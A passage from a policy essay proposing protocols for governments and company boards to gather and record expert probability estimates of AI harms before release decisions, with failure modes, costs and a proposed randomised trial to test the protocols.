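9. **Require an answer.** Within 60 days, the minister must state which probability the government is using and why, or explain how it is making decisions without one.

The last step deals with estimates that reach decision-makers but have no effect. A minister could still dismiss the experts' figures, but would have to give a reason, which others could compare with how the government treats low estimates.

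### A shorter protocol for company boards

A board needs estimates about a particular system before a particular release, so its version is narrower. It is also only a proposal.

1. **Ask the right people.** An outside firm asks everyone who tested the system, and a random sample of 40 other technical staff, for the probability of two or three defined harms within a year of release.
2. **Send the results to everyone at once.** The independent directors and the chief executive receive both groups' distributions on the same day, at least ten days before the release decision.
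3. **Hear real disagreement.** The directors question one person with a high estimate and one with a low estimate, without managers present. Either can answer in writing through the firm.
4. **Record the decision.** The minutes state the probability the board relied on, and the firm later scores the questions that have resolved.

The first step includes all the testers because a random sample can easily miss something only a few people know. If three people in a technical staff of 1,000 have seen a dangerous result, a random sample of 40 would miss all three about 88% of the time.

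### How the protocols could fail

Random selection stops campaigners from volunteering, but some will be chosen anyway and may exaggerate their estimates. If five of the twenty experts whose real estimate is 30% wrote 100% instead, the mean of the full hundred would rise from 10.8% to 14.3%, while the median would stay at 10%. A reader who saw both figures and a cluster of answers at 100% would have good reason to read those experts' arguments closely. The board's panel is harder to protect from exaggeration because the testers may be a few people who know each other and can agree on their answers beforehand.

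**Capture.** A government that can't change the results could still cut the budget or appoint a friendly director. A five-year budget makes cuts slower and more visible, but a determined legislature could repeal the whole arrangement. Companies could lobby for a definition of "technical staff" that leaves out their safety teams. The outside firm that works for a board may want to win the next contract, so the independent directors should appoint it for a single fixed term, and it shouldn't sell the company anything else.

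**Cost.** Suppose a government invites 600 experts and pays $300 for each of 400 replies and $1,000 for each of 50 follow-up interviews. That comes to $170,000, and with a small permanent staff the whole survey might cost $1–2 million a year. The company version uses about an hour of each person's time. False alarms could cost much more, since an estimate that was too high might lead a company to delay a useful product for months. Lawyers may also object to a written record that a court could later read. Some companies will therefore refuse to take part unless a regulator or insurer requires it.

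Some pressures can favour high estimates over low ones. The commissioning body might find that alarming results bring it attention and money. Journalists will probably quote the highest minority statement, and employees at a company whose founders talk about extinction may be reluctant to give an estimate as low as 0.1%. Low estimates should therefore get the same protection and prominence as high ones, and the body's budget shouldn't depend on its findings. The short-term questions also help identify forecasters who routinely overestimate risk, because they include harms that may not happen. They can't show whether those forecasters are wrong about extinction.

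Neither protocol would correct a mistake that the experts share. Even a perfect survey of NASA's engineers would have understated the danger of the early shuttle flights by a factor of about ten.

### A randomised trial

Researchers could use a simulated product, whose risk they have set themselves, to test whether an estimate reaches a decision-maker intact under these protocols. They would need a simulation because nobody can test the protocols by waiting to see whether AI causes a catastrophe.

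The trial would recruit 360 teams from engineering firms and government departments. Each team would have four engineers, a manager and an executive. Each engineer would study different test records from a product with a failure risk between 5% and 40%. The manager would decide the engineers' bonuses, so they could lose money by annoying the manager. In a randomly chosen half of the teams, the executive would earn more by launching on time. In the other half, the executive would receive a larger budget if the product seemed dangerous, creating the opposite pressure.

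Half of each group would use ordinary reporting, in which the engineers brief the manager and the manager briefs the executive. The others would use the board protocol. The main measure would be the executive's final estimate minus the estimate that all the engineers' evidence supports. If that error typically varies by about 12 percentage points between teams, 90 teams in each of the four conditions would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two methods:

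$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 12^2}{5^2}\approx 90$$

The researchers should state in advance what would count as failure. The protocol should bring the average error closer to zero both when the executive wants good news and when the executive wants bad news. Raising estimates by the same amount in both cases would not be a success, because it would also raise estimates that were already too high. The researchers should also record whether executives make better launch decisions, since executives may ignore the more accurate estimates.

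A bonus is a weaker incentive than a career or millions of dollars in equity, so the trial could understate both the filtering and the benefit of removing it. The first government survey could measure the filtering among real AI experts by randomly assigning them to answer anonymously or under their own names. Earlier surveys on AI risk lack this comparison. If the two groups gave similar estimates and refused to answer about equally often, the government could let experts sign their estimates and could then question them in person.
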